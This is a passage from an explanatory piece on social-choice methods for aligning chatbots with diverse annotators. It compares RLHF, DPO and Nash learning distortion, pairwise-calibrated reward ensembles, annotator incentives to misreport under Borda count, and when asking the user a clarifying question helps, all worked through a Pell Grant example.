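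We can put the Pell Grant example on this scale by giving each person's worse option a utility of 0 and dividing the gaps by 10. Mentioning the grant then has a utility of 1 for the poorer students, and omitting it has a utility of 0.1 for the others, so the averages are 0.2 and 0.08. With s = 10, choices are slightly noisy and mentioning the grant wins 41.5% of comparisons. Nash learning selects the response that omits it, which has 40% of the maximum average utility. If the poorer students made up 31.5% of users, mentioning the grant would still narrowly lose, but its average utility would be 4.6 times that of omitting it. The worst cases in the theory also have a minority with a lot at stake and a majority that mildly disagrees.

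Gölz and colleagues prove that when RLHF has no limit on how far the chatbot can move from the starting model, its distortion is at most D(s)², or 25 when s is 10. For large s, the distortion is at least about s, twice the figure for Nash learning. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their model.

A limit on that distance can make RLHF much worse. With s = 10, their construction works out roughly like this:

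| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for almost everyone | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for one person in 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The starting model almost never produces c, and the limit keeps c rare, so training can only choose between a and b. Response a has about 500 times the average utility of b. But b wins 0.0245% of its comparisons with c because of its few devoted supporters, while a wins only 0.0223%. If c appears about 25,000 times as often as a or b in the training pairs, these win rates determine the ranking, and RLHF ranks b first. Nash learning compares a with b directly and chooses a, which 73% of people prefer.

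Few developers would collect data this unbalanced. The example depends on a huge mismatch between the responses annotators compare and the ones the starting model produces, and Gölz and colleagues do not establish how badly RLHF can perform when the two match. Like the rule that favours the worst-off group, the ratio depends on where zero is set on each person's utility scale. If omitting the grant is worth 0 to everyone, its average utility is 0 and the ratio is infinite.

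### Several reward functions that match the vote

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, look for a small set of reward functions, called an ensemble, and train a separate chatbot on each instead of choosing a single winner. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of its functions that favour one response over the other equals the share of annotators who do. If 20% of annotators want to see the grant information, an ensemble of five could have one function that favours mentioning it and four that favour omitting it.

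The method needs no annotator identities or predefined groups. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed for an average calibration error of ε grows no faster than 1/ε. Halving the error therefore requires at most about twice as many functions, however many annotators there are. They also prove that a developer can leave out functions with outlying preferences and keep the ensemble nearly calibrated.

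As with POPL, the functions need not describe real groups. An ensemble calibrated to Population 3 is also calibrated to Population 4. An ensemble calibrated to the wavering population A would split 60–40.

An ensemble also leaves open which chatbot each user gets. If the developer assigns the five chatbots at random, only one poorer student in five sees the grant information, and average utility is 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. If users can pick the chatbot that suits them, the poorer students get the information, the others avoid it, and average utility rises to 2.

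### Why annotators might misreport

Any rule that turns labels into decisions gives people a reason to think about the effect of their labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda count. Suppose five annotators rank three responses, and each response earns two points for a first place and one for a second:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
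| Three annotators rank a, b, c | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two annotators rank b, a, c | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Total with honest labels | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Total if the two claim to rank b, c, a | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The two supporters of b make b win by claiming to prefer c to a. In a preference dataset, they would only have to mislabel comparisons between a and c. The same lie fails under majority comparisons, because a still beats both b and c by three to two.

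Majority rules can still reward other lies. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every deterministic rule that can select three or more outcomes sometimes rewards misreporting, unless one person always decides. Averaging self-reported utilities is especially easy to exploit. The well-off students in the Pell Grant example could get the grant information removed by claiming that it lowers their utility by 3 instead of 1. Under the response-time method, an annotator could probably fake a strong preference by answering quickly.

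A rule that relies on chance can remove the incentive to lie. For example, a developer could draw two responses and one annotator at random, and use whichever of the two that annotator prefers. A label then matters only when it decides between those two responses, so annotators never gain by lying. Each response's probability of being chosen is proportional to its Borda points. With honest labels in the example above, a has a 53% chance and b has a 47% chance. If the supporters of b lie about c, the result is worse for them, because b stays at 47% while a falls to 40% and c rises to 13%.

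However, this rule often makes the chatbot give a poor response. Even if everyone ranks the same response first among ten, the rule selects it only 20% of the time. Choosing a random annotator's favourite is also strategy-proof and would always select a unanimous favourite, but it never selects a compromise that is everyone's second choice. Under either rule, the chatbot would mention the grant to 20% of users, for an average utility of 0.24 instead of the possible 1.2.

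How much this matters depends on who gives the labels. A paid contractor who will never use the chatbot has little reason to lie. Customers who label responses for their own assistant, as in the Pell Grant example, have more to gain by lying, and an organised group could shift the results far more than one person.

### Asking the user or giving several answers

Many of these conflicts arise only because the chatbot does not know whom it is talking to. In the Pell Grant example it could ask whether the student wants information about aid for low-income families. If the question costs every user k in time and annoyance, the average utility is

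$$0.8 \times (-k) + 0.2 \times (10 - k) = 2 - k.$$

Asking is better on average than always mentioning the grant if k is below 0.8. The well-off students also prefer being asked to getting the full information if k is below 1. If the assistant asks, nobody has to weigh one group's gain against the other's loss, except for the small burden of the question.

A chatbot could instead add one line saying that such aid exists and offering to explain more. Suppose the line makes the response 0.1 worse for everyone, and a share f of the poorer students follow it up and gain 10. The average is then 2f − 0.1, which exceeds 1.2 only if f is above 65%. If students who have never heard of the grant tend to skip the line, full information is better.

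Both approaches work best when the stakes are high, the question takes little effort and the user knows the answer. They are wasteful for small matters of taste, such as whether to use bullet points. A distributional reward model could help a developer find prompts where asking might be worthwhile, although a large fitted variance does not always mean people disagree. Training may discourage asking, since the language-model judge in Zhang and colleagues' WildBench test usually gave lower scores to requests for clarification.

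Asking users what they want does not help when the response affects other people. Someone who wants instructions for vandalism will say so, but the people whose property would be damaged are not in the conversation. Shirali and colleagues similarly suggest that one policy for everyone may be preferable where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.
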